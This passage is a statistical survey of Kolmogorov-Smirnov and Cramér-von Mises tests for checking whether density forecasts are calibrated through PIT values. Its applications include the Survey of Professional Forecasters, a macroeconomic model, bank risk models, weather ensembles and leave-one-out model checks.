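The KS and Cramér-von Mises statistics are calculated in the usual way from V(r), which is √P times the gap at r between the empirical CDF of the PIT values and the 45-degree line, where P is the number of forecasts. Massey's graphical version of the KS test also works here, with lines drawn 1.339/√P above and below the 45-degree line. With 80 forecasts, that distance is 0.150.

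The textbook 5 percent critical value is 1.358, usually rounded to 1.36, and Rossi and Sekhposyan reported that it made their test slightly too cautious. Their own value, 1.34, is lower because of how they simulated it. They drew a million random paths from the limiting distribution of V, each at 1,001 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, and took the value that 5 percent of the maxima exceeded. The true peak of a path nearly always lies between two of these points, so the highest sampled point falls short of it. A path with independent steps moves by about √0.001, or 0.032, from one point to the next, and the average shortfall is 0.58 times that, or 0.018. Subtracting 0.018 from 1.358 gives 1.340. The same subtraction turns the textbook values for 10 percent and 1 percent into 1.205 and 1.609, close to the simulated values of 1.205 and 1.607. The simulated Cramér-von Mises value, 0.460, matches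 the textbook because averaging over the points introduces almost no error.

Using 1.339 instead of 1.358 does little harm. Exact critical values for finite samples are also below 1.358, at about 1.338 for 80 forecasts and 1.342 for 120, which are typical sample sizes in macroeconomics. In very long samples, comparing the exact largest gap with 1.339 leads to rejecting 5.5 percent of correct forecasts instead of 5 percent. Rossi and Sekhposyan also described how to obtain exact critical values for any P by drawing P uniform numbers many times and calculating the statistic each time.

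They simulated separate values for testers who care about only part of the distribution.

| Part of the distribution tested | KS, 5 percent | Cramér-von Mises, 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.339 | 0.460 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.996 | 0.335 |
| Lower half | 1.255 | 0.516 |
| Middle half | 1.330 | 0.714 |
| Lowest and highest quarters together | 1.100 | 0.270 |

The Cramér-von Mises critical values in the lower rows apply to the average squared gap over the chosen part of the range, which is the integral of the squared gap divided by the width of that part. The critical value for the middle half is therefore larger than the one for the whole range, even though the integral over the middle half can never exceed the integral over the whole range. A test that uses the integral without dividing by the width will reject too rarely.

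Puig Codina (2020), in *Tests for correct specification of conditional predictive densities*, published R code for the tests and suggested using the left-tail version to check banks' forecasts of expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which the Basel III rules on bank capital rely on. The left-tail version is more sensitive, but the gain is limited. With 250 daily forecasts, the band for the lowest quarter is 0.063 wide on each side, compared with 0.085 for the whole distribution. The curve crosses the upper line at the fifth percentile only if more than 11.3 percent of outcomes fall in the bottom 5 percent of the forecast distribution, and it cannot cross the lower line there even if none do.

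### Overlapping forecasts

For forecasts several steps ahead, the null still implies uniform PIT values but not independent ones, so the critical value depends on the data. In their January 2016 draft, Rossi and Sekhposyan estimated the covariance of V between every pair of points, using Newey and West's weights. They then drew random paths with that covariance and set the critical value at the level that 5 percent of the paths' maxima exceeded. According to Puig Codina, the published version uses a block bootstrap for this step.

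In the draft's simulations of two-step forecasts, the test at the 5 percent level rejected correct forecasts between 4.6 and 12.3 percent of the time. With 1,000 forecasts, the rate was about 7 percent. These conditions were mild, because neighbouring errors had a correlation of only 0.19, compared with 0.83 for the six-month forecasts in the previous section.

The block length needs care at such horizons. Puig Codina's code defaults to the cube root of the number of forecasts, rounded down, which gives 4 for ten years of monthly data. Six-month forecasts overlap over five lags, so blocks of four would give a variance of about 3.2 for the average of the inverse normal transforms instead of the true 6, and the test would reject too often. Chevillon (2014), in *Multi-step Forecast Error Corrections*, proposed fitting a moving average, the pattern that correct overlapping forecasts should show,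 and using it to correct for the dependence. He reported that the method worked reliably in simulations and on real data.

### Can the null hypothesis be true?

A forecaster who estimates parameters from a short window will not get them exactly right, so the null that her forecasts are correct as issued looks false. For it to hold, each outcome would have to come from a distribution centred on her estimate. Rossi and Sekhposyan set up their simulations this way. In one example, the forecaster ignores the effect of the latest value and uses the average of the last R values. The null holds only because they added a term to the process that moves the true mean to her average in every period.

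Suppose outcomes are independent and normal, and a forecaster issues a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the last R observations. Her forecasts are a little too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in her estimates. With R = 10, the largest gap between the CDF of her PIT values and the 45-degree line is about 0.027, and by Massey's bound it takes about 2,500 forecasts to guarantee at least an even chance of rejection. With R = 40, the gap is about 0.007 and the required number is about 41,000. A macroeconomist with 100 forecasts need not worry that the test will reject a good model merely because she had to estimate it.

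The larger problem is that re-estimation makes the textbook test reject too rarely, as the formulas for rolling windows showed. The effect grows with the ratio of forecasts to window length. With a window of 40 and 960 forecasts, the standard deviation of the scaled gap at the median is about 0.31, instead of the 0.50 assumed in Kolmogorov's table. The smaller value is almost the same as when a distribution is tested on the data used to fit it. The KS test then rejects the correct model well under 1 percent of the time, and it also loses power against wrong models.

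The reported sizes do not show this, because a null that holds by construction gives independent uniform PIT values, and any correctly calculated KS test has the right size on those. In the main design, with 5,000 simulations per case, windows of 25 to 200 observations and 25 to 1,000 forecasts, the KS test rejected between 4.1 and 6.0 percent of the time. In a second design, based on forecasts of US output growth from the gap between long and short interest rates, it rejected only 2.1 percent of the time with the longest window and 1,000 forecasts. If the null had held exactly, the window could not have affected the rate, so the simulated data probably met it only approximately.

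A forecaster who omits relevant information also violates this null. The earlier forecaster, who used only the latest value of a series that depends on its last two, satisfies Corradi and Swanson's null but violates this one. Her PIT values are dependent, so 1.339 is not the right critical value for her test.

In a worked example, Puig Codina simulated a series in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus a normal shock, and made 150 forecasts with a correct model estimated on rolling windows of 70 observations. The KS statistic was 0.71, well below the critical value of 1.35. He then issued the long-run distribution of the series every period, a deliberately wrong forecast, and the statistic rose to 1.58. The PIT values of this forecast are uniform, and the test rejected it because they are dependent. The dependence multiplies the variance of the gap at the median by about six,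 and that gap alone would leave the band in about 28 percent of such samples. A longer sample would not have made rejection certain, and the graph would have wrongly suggested a fault in the shape of the distribution.

### Power against the wrong shape

The draft measured power with 960 forecasts from windows of 40 observations. The forecasts were normal with a variance of 1, and the outcomes had t-distributed errors, which have fatter tails when there are fewer degrees of freedom.

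| Degrees of freedom | KS test | Cramér-von Mises test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| 7 | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 48.5% | 43.9% |
| 4 | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has a variance of 1.67, so the forecasts understated the variance by 40 percent. The KS test still missed the error in half of the trials because the largest gap between the two CDFs is only 0.030. Massey's bound would require about 1,900 forecasts for an even chance of rejection, twice as many as the test needed, so the bound is very pessimistic when the gap between the CDFs has two bulges. Berkowitz's test would have an even chance with fewer than 100 forecasts because it tests the mean and variance directly, and the variance here is two thirds too large.

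### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

Rossi and Sekhposyan applied the test to the survey's average probability forecasts of US inflation and output growth from the third quarter of 1981 to the end of 2011. They fitted a normal distribution to each average because panellists assign probabilities to ranges. They then compared each fitted distribution with the growth rate in the first official figures, since forecasters were not trying to predict later revisions.

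| Forecast | KS statistic | Cramér-von Mises statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth, current year | 1.53 (rejected) | 0.77 (rejected) |
| Output growth, next year | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Inflation, current year | 3.98 (rejected) | 5.07 (rejected) |
| Inflation, next year | 3.73 (rejected) | 5.89 (rejected) |

The curves show that too many outcomes for current-year inflation fell in the middle of the distribution, so the panel had exaggerated the chance of both high and low inflation. For next-year inflation, far too many outcomes fell in the lower half. For current-year output growth, too few fell in the left tail. Economists had found the survey's point forecasts of inflation hard to beat, so the result is a warning that good point forecasts do not guarantee a good distribution.

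The table treats the quarterly PIT values as independent, but they are not. Four consecutive surveys forecast the same calendar-year figure, so the 122 surveys cover only about 31 outcomes. If the four PIT values for each year were identical, the sample would in effect be 31 observations, and each scaled statistic would shrink by about half. The statistic for current-year output growth would fall to 0.77, and the test would no longer reject those forecasts. The two inflation statistics would fall to 2.0 and 1.9, still well above the critical value of 1.339. Forecasts for neighbouring years can also share errors, but the test would still reject the next-year inflation forecasts unless the 122 PIT values contained less information than about 16 independent ones.

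The problem is harder to see in a plot of the forecasts over time, because realised inflation stayed inside the panel's 90 percent interval throughout the sample. If the interval were correct, about one outcome in ten would fall outside it, and the chance that 31 independent outcomes would all stay inside would be about 4 percent.

For next-year inflation, the authors suspected that the forecast mean was biased. Outcomes were on average 0.69 percentage points below the forecast mean, with a t-statistic of −5.38. When the authors lowered every forecast by that amount, the test no longer rejected. They called the correction infeasible because a forecaster in 1985 could not have known the average error up to 2011. This result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the correction came from the same data as the test and, as Lilliefors had shown, fitting the mean pulls the curve towards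 the diagonal.

The histograms of Diebold and colleagues suggested a fault in the density forecasts of next-year output growth, but the KS test did not reject those forecasts on the same PIT values. Rossi and Sekhposyan attributed the disagreement to the histogram's bands, which allow for chance variation in each bar separately but not in all the bars together.

### A macroeconomic model

The 2016 draft also tested the model of Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, a standard model of the US economy in which prices and wages adjust slowly. Rossi and Sekhposyan re-estimated it each quarter on the latest 80 observations and produced 80 one-quarter-ahead forecasts for each of seven variables, from 1985 to 2004.

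| Variable | KS statistic |
|---|---|
| Consumption | 2.22 (rejected) |
| Federal funds rate | 1.87 (rejected) |
| Output growth | 1.44 (rejected) |
| Inflation | 1.24 |
| Wages | 1.15 |
| Hours worked | 0.97 |
| Investment | 0.69 |

For consumption and output growth, too few outcomes fell in the lowest part of the forecast distribution. For the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the US central bank steers, too few fell in either tail, so the forecasts were too wide. A likely reason is that the estimation windows for the early forecasts included data from the turbulent 1970s, while the years after 1985 were unusually calm. The null hypothesis also covers the choice of an 80-quarter window, so the forecasts can fail the test even if the model describes the economy correctly.

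Running seven tests raises the chance of a false rejection. Dividing the 5 percent level by seven raises the critical value to about 1.68. Consumption and the interest rate still fail, but output growth, with a p-value of about 0.03, now passes. The Cramér-von Mises test agreed with the KS test on all seven variables at the unadjusted 5 percent level. The abstract of the 2019 article mentions only the survey, and Rossi and Sekhposyan describe the test there as a joint test of the model and its estimation technique.

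### Forecasts that fail only part of the time

The survey's inflation forecasts may have had different faults in 1982 and 2010. An ordinary KS test pools all the PIT values, so errors from different periods can cancel. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013), in *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, had already built a test for this case. Its null hypothesis is that the PIT values are uniform at every point in time, not just on average. Unlike the later work, this test evaluates the density at the values to which the parameter estimates converge, so its critical values correct for estimation error.

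Let V(τ, r) be the scaled gap at r, counting only the first share τ of the forecasts but still dividing by √P. V(1, r) is then the ordinary scaled gap. The statistic is the largest value, over all split points τ and all r, of

Q(τ, r) = [V(τ, r) − τ · V(1, r)]² + V(1, r)²

The second square is the ordinary KS comparison. The first is zero when the gap builds up at a steady rate and large when the early forecasts contribute more or less than their proportional share. Averaging Q over τ and r instead gives a Cramér-von Mises version.

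Suppose a forecaster's mean is too low by half a standard deviation in the first 100 periods and too high by the same amount in the next 100. Over all 200 periods, the distribution of the PIT values differs from uniform by at most 0.029. Scaled by √200, this gap is 0.41, or about 1.1 standard deviations at that point, so the ordinary test will probably accept the forecasts. In the first half alone, the expected gap at the median is −0.19. At τ = ½ and the median, V(τ, r) − τ · V(1, r) then has an expected value of about −1.35, more than five times its standard deviation of 0.25 under the null.

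The tester has to simulate the critical values, using an estimate of the long-run covariance of the gaps. This makes the test valid for overlapping forecasts and for models that omit some past information. Rossi and Sekhposyan also tried a bootstrap, but the test had poor size in early simulations.

They applied the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found faults that changed over time in its forecasts of both output growth and inflation. For current-year forecasts, the estimated break was in the second quarter of 1979 for inflation and the last quarter of 1985 for output growth. They linked the inflation break to the start of Paul Volcker's chairmanship of the Federal Reserve, when monetary policy changed sharply. For next-year forecasts, the breaks came in the mid to late 1990s, and the one for output growth was not statistically significant. The forecasts were generally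 wrong both before and after the breaks, but in different ways, so a single bias correction, such as the 0.69 points above, would probably not suit the whole period.

Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) tested density forecasts of US output growth and inflation, drawn from a large macroeconomic data set, for uniformity, serial correlation and constancy over time. Each forecast was a normal density from a simple regression of the series on its own past values and one other predictor. Most of these forecasts failed at least one test. A simple average of the densities did better for output growth, and an average weighted by each model's past fit did better for inflation. A correct forecast will fail at least one of several tests more than 5 percent of the time, but the averages that passed faced the same tests.

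### Starting from the PIT values

The 2019 theory requires an estimation window of fixed length, so it excludes forecasters who re-estimate their models on all the data so far. It also excludes outcomes that wander without limit. Ganics and Puig Codina (2025), in *Simple Tests for the Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, removed both restrictions by making assumptions directly about the PIT values, instead of deriving their behaviour from assumptions about the data and the estimation method. Their framework covers rolling and expanding windows, and stationary and non-stationary series.

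The data need not be stationary, as a random walk shows. Suppose each value equals the previous one plus a standard normal shock. The series does not revert to a fixed mean, and its variance grows without limit. But a forecaster who issues a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the latest value, gets the PIT value Φ(shock), and these values are independent and uniform. The KS test uses only the PIT values, so the nonstationarity of the series does not affect it. Dawid's prequential rule, that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes, supports the same conclusion.

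Testing a hypothesis about the PIT values rather than the densities also answers much of the objection that the null is never true. Suppose the forecaster with independent normal outcomes uses all past observations. After n observations, she issues a t distribution instead of a normal one, with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on their average, and with scale s√(1 + 1/n), where s is the sample standard deviation. The extra width allows for her uncertainty about the mean and variance. Her density never equals the true normal density, so Rossi and Sekhposyan's null is false in every period. Yet her PIT values are exactly uniform and independent from the third observation on. A null hypothesis about PIT values can therefore be true for a forecaster who estimates her parameters, if her density allows for the estimation error.

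With a rolling window, the same t forecasts still have uniform PIT values, but these are no longer independent, and the test again rejects too rarely. A general theory extends familiar tests to more settings, but it cannot remove dependence among the PIT values that the forecasting method creates.

Ganics and Puig Codina reported favourable size and power in simulations. They then forecast growth in US industrial production with an unobserved components model, which splits a series into unobserved parts, such as a trend and temporary movements. They found that, at both monthly and quarterly frequencies, the forecasts were calibrated only when the model included stochastic volatility, meaning that the variance of the shocks changes randomly over time.

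The history of the series makes the result plausible. From 1960 to early 2016, monthly growth at an annual rate had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points and a kurtosis of 7.5, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A mixture of calm and turbulent periods produces such a distribution even if the shocks in each period are normal. Forecasts from a model with constant variance would be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in recessions.

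### Choosing forecasts by their distance from uniformity

These figures come from an earlier study of industrial production, which used the KS statistic to build forecasts instead of testing them. Gánics (2017), in *Optimal density forecast combinations*, considered a forecaster who issues a weighted average of several models' densities. The CDF of the combination is the same weighted average of the models' CDFs, so its PIT value is the same weighted average of theirs, which makes the weights simple to find. The forecaster collects the models' PIT values over the last G periods and chooses the nonnegative weights, summing to 1, that bring the combined PIT values as close to uniform as possible.

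Gánics measured closeness with the KS, Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling statistics. He compared the resulting weights with those that maximise the average log score, which amounts to minimising the estimated Kullback-Leibler distance from the true density. He proved that each of the four methods gives weights that converge to the best ones for its own measure of distance, whether or not the true density is among the possible combinations.

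In one of his simulations, the true forecast density was a mixture of two normals with the same mean, variances of 1 and 9, and weights of 0.4 and 0.6. He also gave the forecaster an irrelevant model, a single normal with the same variance as the mixture, 5.8, whose correct weight was zero. The table shows the average weight that the irrelevant model received in 2,000 simulations.

| Periods used to choose the weights | KS | Cramér-von Mises | Anderson-Darling | Log score |
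|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

KS did worst of the four methods at every sample size. The CDFs of the mixture and the irrelevant normal differ by at most 0.057, and the KS band does not narrow to that width until about 560 observations. With fewer observations, sampling noise at a single point easily outweighs the difference between the models, while the other measures use the whole curve. When the models put their probability in clearly different places, so that the true density had two separate peaks, all four methods found the right weights even with 80 periods. Gánics recommended Anderson-Darling or the log score.

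The log score can also distinguish between two models that both have uniform PIT values when one is sharper, as it does with the ideal and climatological forecasters. Gánics noted that putting all the weight on either of two such models gives a distance of zero, so the distance cannot decide between them. This happens with the two forecasters who each used one past value of an autoregression.

For industrial production, he used five regressions, estimated on rolling windows of 120 months, and chose new weights each month from the previous 180 sets of PIT values. One regression contained only past growth, and each of the others added one predictor: housing permits, new orders, share returns, or the gap between corporate bond yields and the federal funds rate. Forecasts for 372 months, from March 1985 to February 2016, beat a combination with equal weights. Housing permits received substantial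 weight in the years before and after the 2008 recession, and bond spreads during and after the crisis. A forecaster can also see from the weights which predictors have been informative. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2022) later applied the approach to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, combining survey densities by minimising the Anderson-Darling distance from uniformity. The method suits surveys because it needs only the densities and the outcomes, not the models behind them.

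### Recalibration that changes over time

A weighted average of calibrated density forecasts is usually too wide. Its variance is the weighted average of the individual variances plus the weighted variance of the means, so it grows as the forecasts' means move further apart. For example, an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 1 and 3 has variance 2.

In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Callum Wu and Jim Griffin correct this by putting the combined CDF through a second function τ, which rises from 0 to 1:

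new forecast CDF = τ(F(y))

For example, if 60 percent of outcomes fall below their forecast medians, τ can have a slope of 1.2 below one half and 0.8 above it. Diebold, Hahn and Tay had corrected exchange rate forecasts similarly, but they estimated a single correction from the first half of the data. Wu and Griffin update τ after each outcome, moving its parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest log score.

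The log score changes by ln τ′(z), where τ′ is the slope of the function and z is the original PIT value. The best choice of τ is the CDF of the PIT values themselves. The expected gain is then the Kullback-Leibler distance between their distribution and the uniform one, which is zero if the forecast is already calibrated. In the example the gain is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or 0.020 per outcome. If the fault reverses and 60 percent of outcomes fall in the upper half, a forecaster who keeps the old correction loses 0.061 per outcome, three times the original gain. τ is allowed to change for this reason, and the instability that Rossi and Sekhposyan found in the survey forecasts suggests that such reversals happen.

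Wu and Griffin correct forecasts with either the CDF of a beta distribution or a spline, which is a curve joined from several pieces. The beta CDF has two parameters and can correct errors in location and spread. The spline can also correct PIT values whose distribution has several peaks. In a further version, a neural network predicts the fault from the shape of the current forecast, because a combined forecast often changes shape before its errors show up in the PIT values. This version had the best log score in simulations where the fault switched between regimes.

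They applied the method to nine exchange rates and US inflation, using two ways of combining forecasts. Recalibration generally brought the PIT values closer to uniform, but the log score improved mainly where the original forecasts were badly calibrated.

Their six tests (four uniformity tests, Berkowitz's test and a correlation test) can detect faults that the KS test alone would miss, including dependence. If the tests were independent, a correct forecast would fail at least one of them 26 percent of the time at the 5 percent level. The actual rate is lower because the tests use the same PIT values, but keeping the overall size at 5 percent still requires higher critical values.

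## Forecasts issued as samples and machine-learning predictions (2001-2026)

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issues 50 simulated temperatures instead of a formula for the forecast distribution. A bank that simulates tomorrow's loss from past price changes and a statistician whose model produces random draws also have only a list of values. Without a CDF, the tester has to estimate each outcome's percentile from the list. How well the KS test then works depends on whether different outcomes are compared with the same list.

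### Ranks in place of percentiles

The tester sorts the n simulated values and finds where the outcome falls among them. It can lie below the smallest, between any two neighbours or above the largest, which gives n + 1 slots. If the outcome and the simulated values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, every ordering of the n + 1 numbers is equally likely, so the outcome has a 1/(n + 1) chance of landing in each slot. The tester doesn't need to know the distribution.

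Meteorologists plot the share of outcomes in each slot as a rank histogram. Its shapes mean the same as in a PIT histogram, so a U shape suggests that the simulations are too close together. The standard reference is Thomas Hamill's 2001 article *Interpretation of Rank Histograms for Verifying Ensemble Forecasts*. Gneiting and colleagues took from it their example of a forecaster whose histogram is nearly flat despite three different errors.

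Ranks cause a small problem for the KS test because they are discrete. With 50 simulations, the share of simulated values below the outcome can only be 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on. Even if the simulations are perfect, one outcome in 51 gets a value of exactly 0, so the CDF of these values starts 0.0196 above the 45-degree line. The KS band narrows to that width at about 4,800 forecasts, and beyond that the test has at least a 50% chance of rejecting a perfect forecaster. Placing each outcome at a random point within its slot fixes this. If k of the n simulated values lie below the outcome and V is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then (k + V)/(n + 1) is exactly uniform for a perfect forecaster.

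### Outcomes with only a few possible values

The same difficulty arises when the outcome itself is discrete, such as a count or a central bank's decision to raise, hold or cut its interest rate. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of a dry day, the forecast CDF jumps from 0 to 0.7 at "dry" and from 0.7 to 1 at "rain", so the plain PIT value can only be 0.7 or 1.

The randomised transform draws a number between the bottom and the top of the jump:

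z = F(y − 1) + V × [F(y) − F(y − 1)]

A dry day gets a random number between 0 and 0.7 and a wet day gets a number between 0.7 and 1, so z is uniform if the forecast is right. The tester can then use Kolmogorov's table, but a different draw of random numbers can change whether the test rejects the forecast.

The non-randomised transform spreads each outcome evenly over its jump. A dry day adds a ramp to the staircase, rising from 0 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 0.7, instead of a single step. The average of the ramps still follows the 45-degree line when the forecasts are correct, but it varies less. At r = 0.35, a dry day contributes 0.5 and a wet day contributes 0, so the variance is 0.0525 per forecast. The randomised transform has a variance of 0.2275, more than four times as much.

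Claudia Czado, Tilmann Gneiting and Leonhard Held used the ramps in 2009 to judge calibration, without a formal test. Kheifets and Velasco (2018), in *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models*, built KS and Cramér-von Mises tests from them. Because the variance now depends on the size of the jumps, Kolmogorov's critical values are too large, and the tester has to simulate them from the fitted model. Kheifets and Velasco also applied the ramps to pairs of neighbouring periods, as Kheifets had done with ordinary PIT values.

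They compared the methods on simulated interest-rate decisions in four categories. The true process depended on the previous month's decision, but the model under test ignored it. The table shows how often the KS test rejected each of four versions of the model at the 5 percent level with 200 months of data.

| Transform | Single periods | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised, one draw | 6-7% | 18-26% |
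| Randomised, average of 50 draws | 10-13% | 85-97% |
| Non-randomised | 11-16% | 91-98% |

The random numbers hid most of the evidence of dependence, and averaging over 50 draws recovered nearly all of it. Averaging should help less for counts with many possible values, because each jump in the distribution function is small.

Kheifets and Velasco found the same pattern in 204 monthly Federal Reserve decisions from 1990 to 2006. The KS test on non-randomised pairs rejected every model that ignored the previous decision, with p-values of 0.003 or less. With one random draw, the p-values for the same models ranged from 0.08 to 0.80.

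### Ranking bank returns against past returns

Banks often rank each day's result among past results. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) examined this practice, which the European Central Bank's 2025 guide to internal models recommends for checking banks' risk models. The i-th smallest of n reference values gets the percentile i/(n + 1), with linear interpolation between neighbours. A separate formula covers outcomes outside the range of the reference values. It gives a loss twice as large as the worst of 252 a percentile of about 1 in 63,500. The bank then tests the percentiles for uniformity, typically with the KS test.

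Suppose the bank ranks m outcomes against the same n past values. If those values came from an unusually calm period, too many outcomes will look extreme, and the same error affects every outcome in the test. Lis showed that when all outcomes share the same reference values, the KS statistic is almost the same as the two-sample statistic, which is the largest gap between the empirical distribution functions of the outcomes and the reference values. An outcome's estimated percentile is within 1/(n + 1) of the share of reference values below it, so comparing the percentiles with the 45-degree line compares the two distribution functions at each outcome. Checking only at the outcomes can understate the largest gap by at most 1/m.

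The typical gap between the empirical distribution functions of m outcomes and n reference values is proportional to √(1/m + 1/n), but Kolmogorov's one-sample table is based on √(1/m) alone. With a trading year of 252 outcomes and 252 reference values, the typical gap is √2 times as large as it would be under the table's scaling. The test rejects when the gap times √m exceeds 1.36, which is the same as a correctly scaled statistic exceeding 1.36/√2, or 0.96. By Kolmogorov's formula, a test with a nominal size of 5 percent therefore rejects about 31 percent of correct models.

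Lis contrasted this with two other arrangements. In the first, each outcome has its own independent reference sample, as in weather forecasting, so the errors in the reference samples average out. Each rank is uniform over the slots and the ranks are independent, so Kolmogorov's table remains a good approximation. In 2,000 simulations with 252 reference values, the spread of the estimated percentiles closely matched that of the exact ones.

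In the second, the bank ranks each day's outcome against the previous 252 days and moves the window forward. Lis found that the percentiles then vary too little, and that the effect grows as the number of outcomes approaches the window length. Near that length, the KS statistic was effectively uncorrelated with the KS statistic calculated from the exact percentiles.

He expected an analytical treatment of the rolling case to be difficult, but the large-sample variance is simple. Each outcome later offsets its own effect, as with parameters estimated on a rolling window, and here the offset is complete once the outcome has passed through the whole window. Only outcomes near the start and end of the record are not fully offset. With as many outcomes as reference values, the variance of the scaled gap is two thirds of its usual value at every percentile.

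The table gives the resulting large-sample rejection rates for a correct model at a nominal 5 percent, with 252 reference values.

| Outcomes tested | Same reference sample throughout | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 7% | 5% |
| 63 | 10% | 5% |
| 126 | 17% | 4% |
| 252 | 31% | 0.8% |
| 504 | 57% | 0.003% |

Two banks with the same correct model and the same data could therefore get opposite errors from the same test. Both errors are easy to correct in large samples. The bank with a fixed reference sample can use the two-sample critical value, which for two samples of 252 is a gap of 0.121 instead of 0.086. The bank with a rolling window can multiply the critical value of 1.36 by √(2/3), which gives 1.11. A longer reference sample also reduces the first bank's error, but the uncorrected test still rejects 7 percent of correct models when there are ten times as many reference values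 as outcomes.

These rejections are correct under Rossi and Sekhposyan's null hypothesis, because no finite list of past returns equals the true distribution. They are false alarms only if the bank is testing whether its method is sound, setting aside chance variation in the returns from one reference year.

### Leaving one observation out

Many statistical models are fitted to data with no natural order in time, so the tester can't forecast later data from earlier data. Bayesian statisticians, who describe uncertainty about a model's parameters with a probability distribution, often leave out one observation, fit the model to the rest, and find the percentile of the omitted value in the model's forecast. Repeating this for each observation gives n PIT values. This takes little computation because they can reweight the draws from one fit to all the data instead of fitting the model n times.

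The method avoids using an observation to forecast itself, which would pull its PIT value towards one half. But each observation still helps to forecast all the others. Suppose the data are normal with a known variance, and the forecast for each observation is centred on the average of the rest. The forecast error is then n/(n − 1) times the observation's distance from the overall average. These distances add up to zero, so if some errors are positive, others must be negative. The staircase therefore lies too close to the 45-degree line, for the same reason as when Lilliefors fitted a curve to the data he tested.

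Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, proved that the covariance between any two of these PIT values is of order 1/n and grows with model complexity. Their formula covers the estimation error that all the forecasts share. In the normal example, this error contributes a positive term, which alone would make the staircase vary too much. Each observation's influence on the forecasts of the others contributes a negative term twice as large.

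Tesso and Vehtari concluded that the dependence vanishes as data accumulate, provided the model does not grow. This is true of each pair of PIT values, but the dependence still affects the KS test in large samples because the number of pairs grows as n² while the covariance shrinks only as 1/n. In the normal example, the standard deviation of the scaled gap at the median stays at 0.30 instead of 0.50, however large the sample.

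Their simulations are consistent with this. They fitted a flexible model to data in 50 groups and counted how often each test rejected a correct model at the 5 percent level in 5,000 trials. The KS test rejected it in 0 to 0.2 percent of trials in all six designs. Its rejection rate stayed at or below 0.1 percent when the sample grew from 250 to 750 observations.

They proposed three tests that avoid the joint distribution of the PIT values. Each one calculates many p-values and combines them:

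- POT-C sorts the PIT values. The i-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows a known beta distribution, which gives a p-value for each position.
- PRIT-C does the same with the height of the staircase at chosen points, using the binomial distribution. It suits PIT values based on ranks.
- PIET-C gives each PIT value z its own p-value, which works out as twice the smaller of z and 1 − z.

To combine the p-values, the tester turns each into tan((0.5 − p) × π) and averages the results. If p is uniform, the transformed value follows the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that a few extreme values dominate the average. Yaowu Liu and Jun Xie proved in 2020 that dependence between the p-values therefore hardly affects the far tail of the average. The test rejects at the 5 percent level when the average exceeds 6.31. For example, if one of 100 p-values is 0.0001 and the rest are 0.5, the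 average is 31.8 and the combined p-value is 0.01.

PIET-C rejected correct models between 4.7 and 5.2 percent of the time in the same six designs. POT-C's rejection rate ranged from 0.4 to 6.8 percent and was lowest where the model was complex relative to the data. In simulations with wrong models, the new tests generally had more power than earlier methods that allow for the dependence, and PIET-C did especially well when the data had fat tails. Tesso and Vehtari nevertheless recommend POT-C as the default because it detects more kinds of fault.

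None of the three is reliable when the data have thinner tails than the model, and their power fell to zero in that experiment. For PIET-C, this happens because forecasts that are too wide leave few PIT values near 0 or 1, so the individual p-values are large and their average moves away from the rejection region.

### The KS statistic as a score

Machine-learning researchers often use the KS statistic to rank or tune models without comparing it to a critical value. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, studied Gaussian processes, models that interpolate an unknown function from a few evaluated points and attach a normal distribution to each prediction. The function is not random, so the PIT value at a single input cannot show whether the predictions are calibrated. Pion and Vazquez drew the inputs at random and checked whether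 the PIT values were uniform across them.

In one example, Pion and Vazquez interpolated a standard test function from 150 points and evaluated the predictions at 1,500 others. The usual maximum likelihood settings gave accurate predictions but poor calibration. They then corrected the predictive distributions in two ways without making the predictions less accurate. One method builds a step function from past errors, and they used the randomised transform to handle its jumps. The other replaces the normal distribution with a family whose tails can be thinner or fatter, and can choose the shape by minimising a KS distance.

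A separate test set suits the KS statistic because the fitted model stays fixed and the new inputs are independent. But when a score is reported without a critical value, readers may mistake noise for a real difference between models. With 1,500 test points, perfectly calibrated predictions would still have a KS statistic of about 0.022 on average, so small differences between models at that level mean little.

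### Interval coverage and folded PIT values

Machine-learning work on calibration usually starts by checking whether 90 percent of outcomes fall inside the 90 percent prediction intervals, 80 percent inside the 80 percent intervals, and so on. Testing each level separately requires stricter critical values. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, replaces these tests with a single KS test.

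The method folds each PIT value around one half:

v = |2z − 1|

Folding a PIT value u around 0.5 gives v = |2u − 1|, so 0.5 becomes 0, and both 0.05 and 0.95 become 0.9. An outcome lies inside the central interval at level λ exactly when v is at or below λ, so the share of outcomes inside the intervals, plotted against λ, is the empirical CDF of v. If the forecasts are calibrated, v is uniform, and Kolmogorov's table applies. For 365 independent, calibrated forecasts, the coverage curve has a 95% chance of staying within 0.071 of the 45-degree line at every λ.

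Folding makes the KS test more sensitive to errors in spread because it adds the staircase's two bulges together. If the true standard deviation is 10 percent larger than forecast, the largest gap rises from 0.023 to 0.046. By Massey's bound, the number of forecasts needed to guarantee a 50 percent chance of detecting the error falls from about 3,500 to 870.

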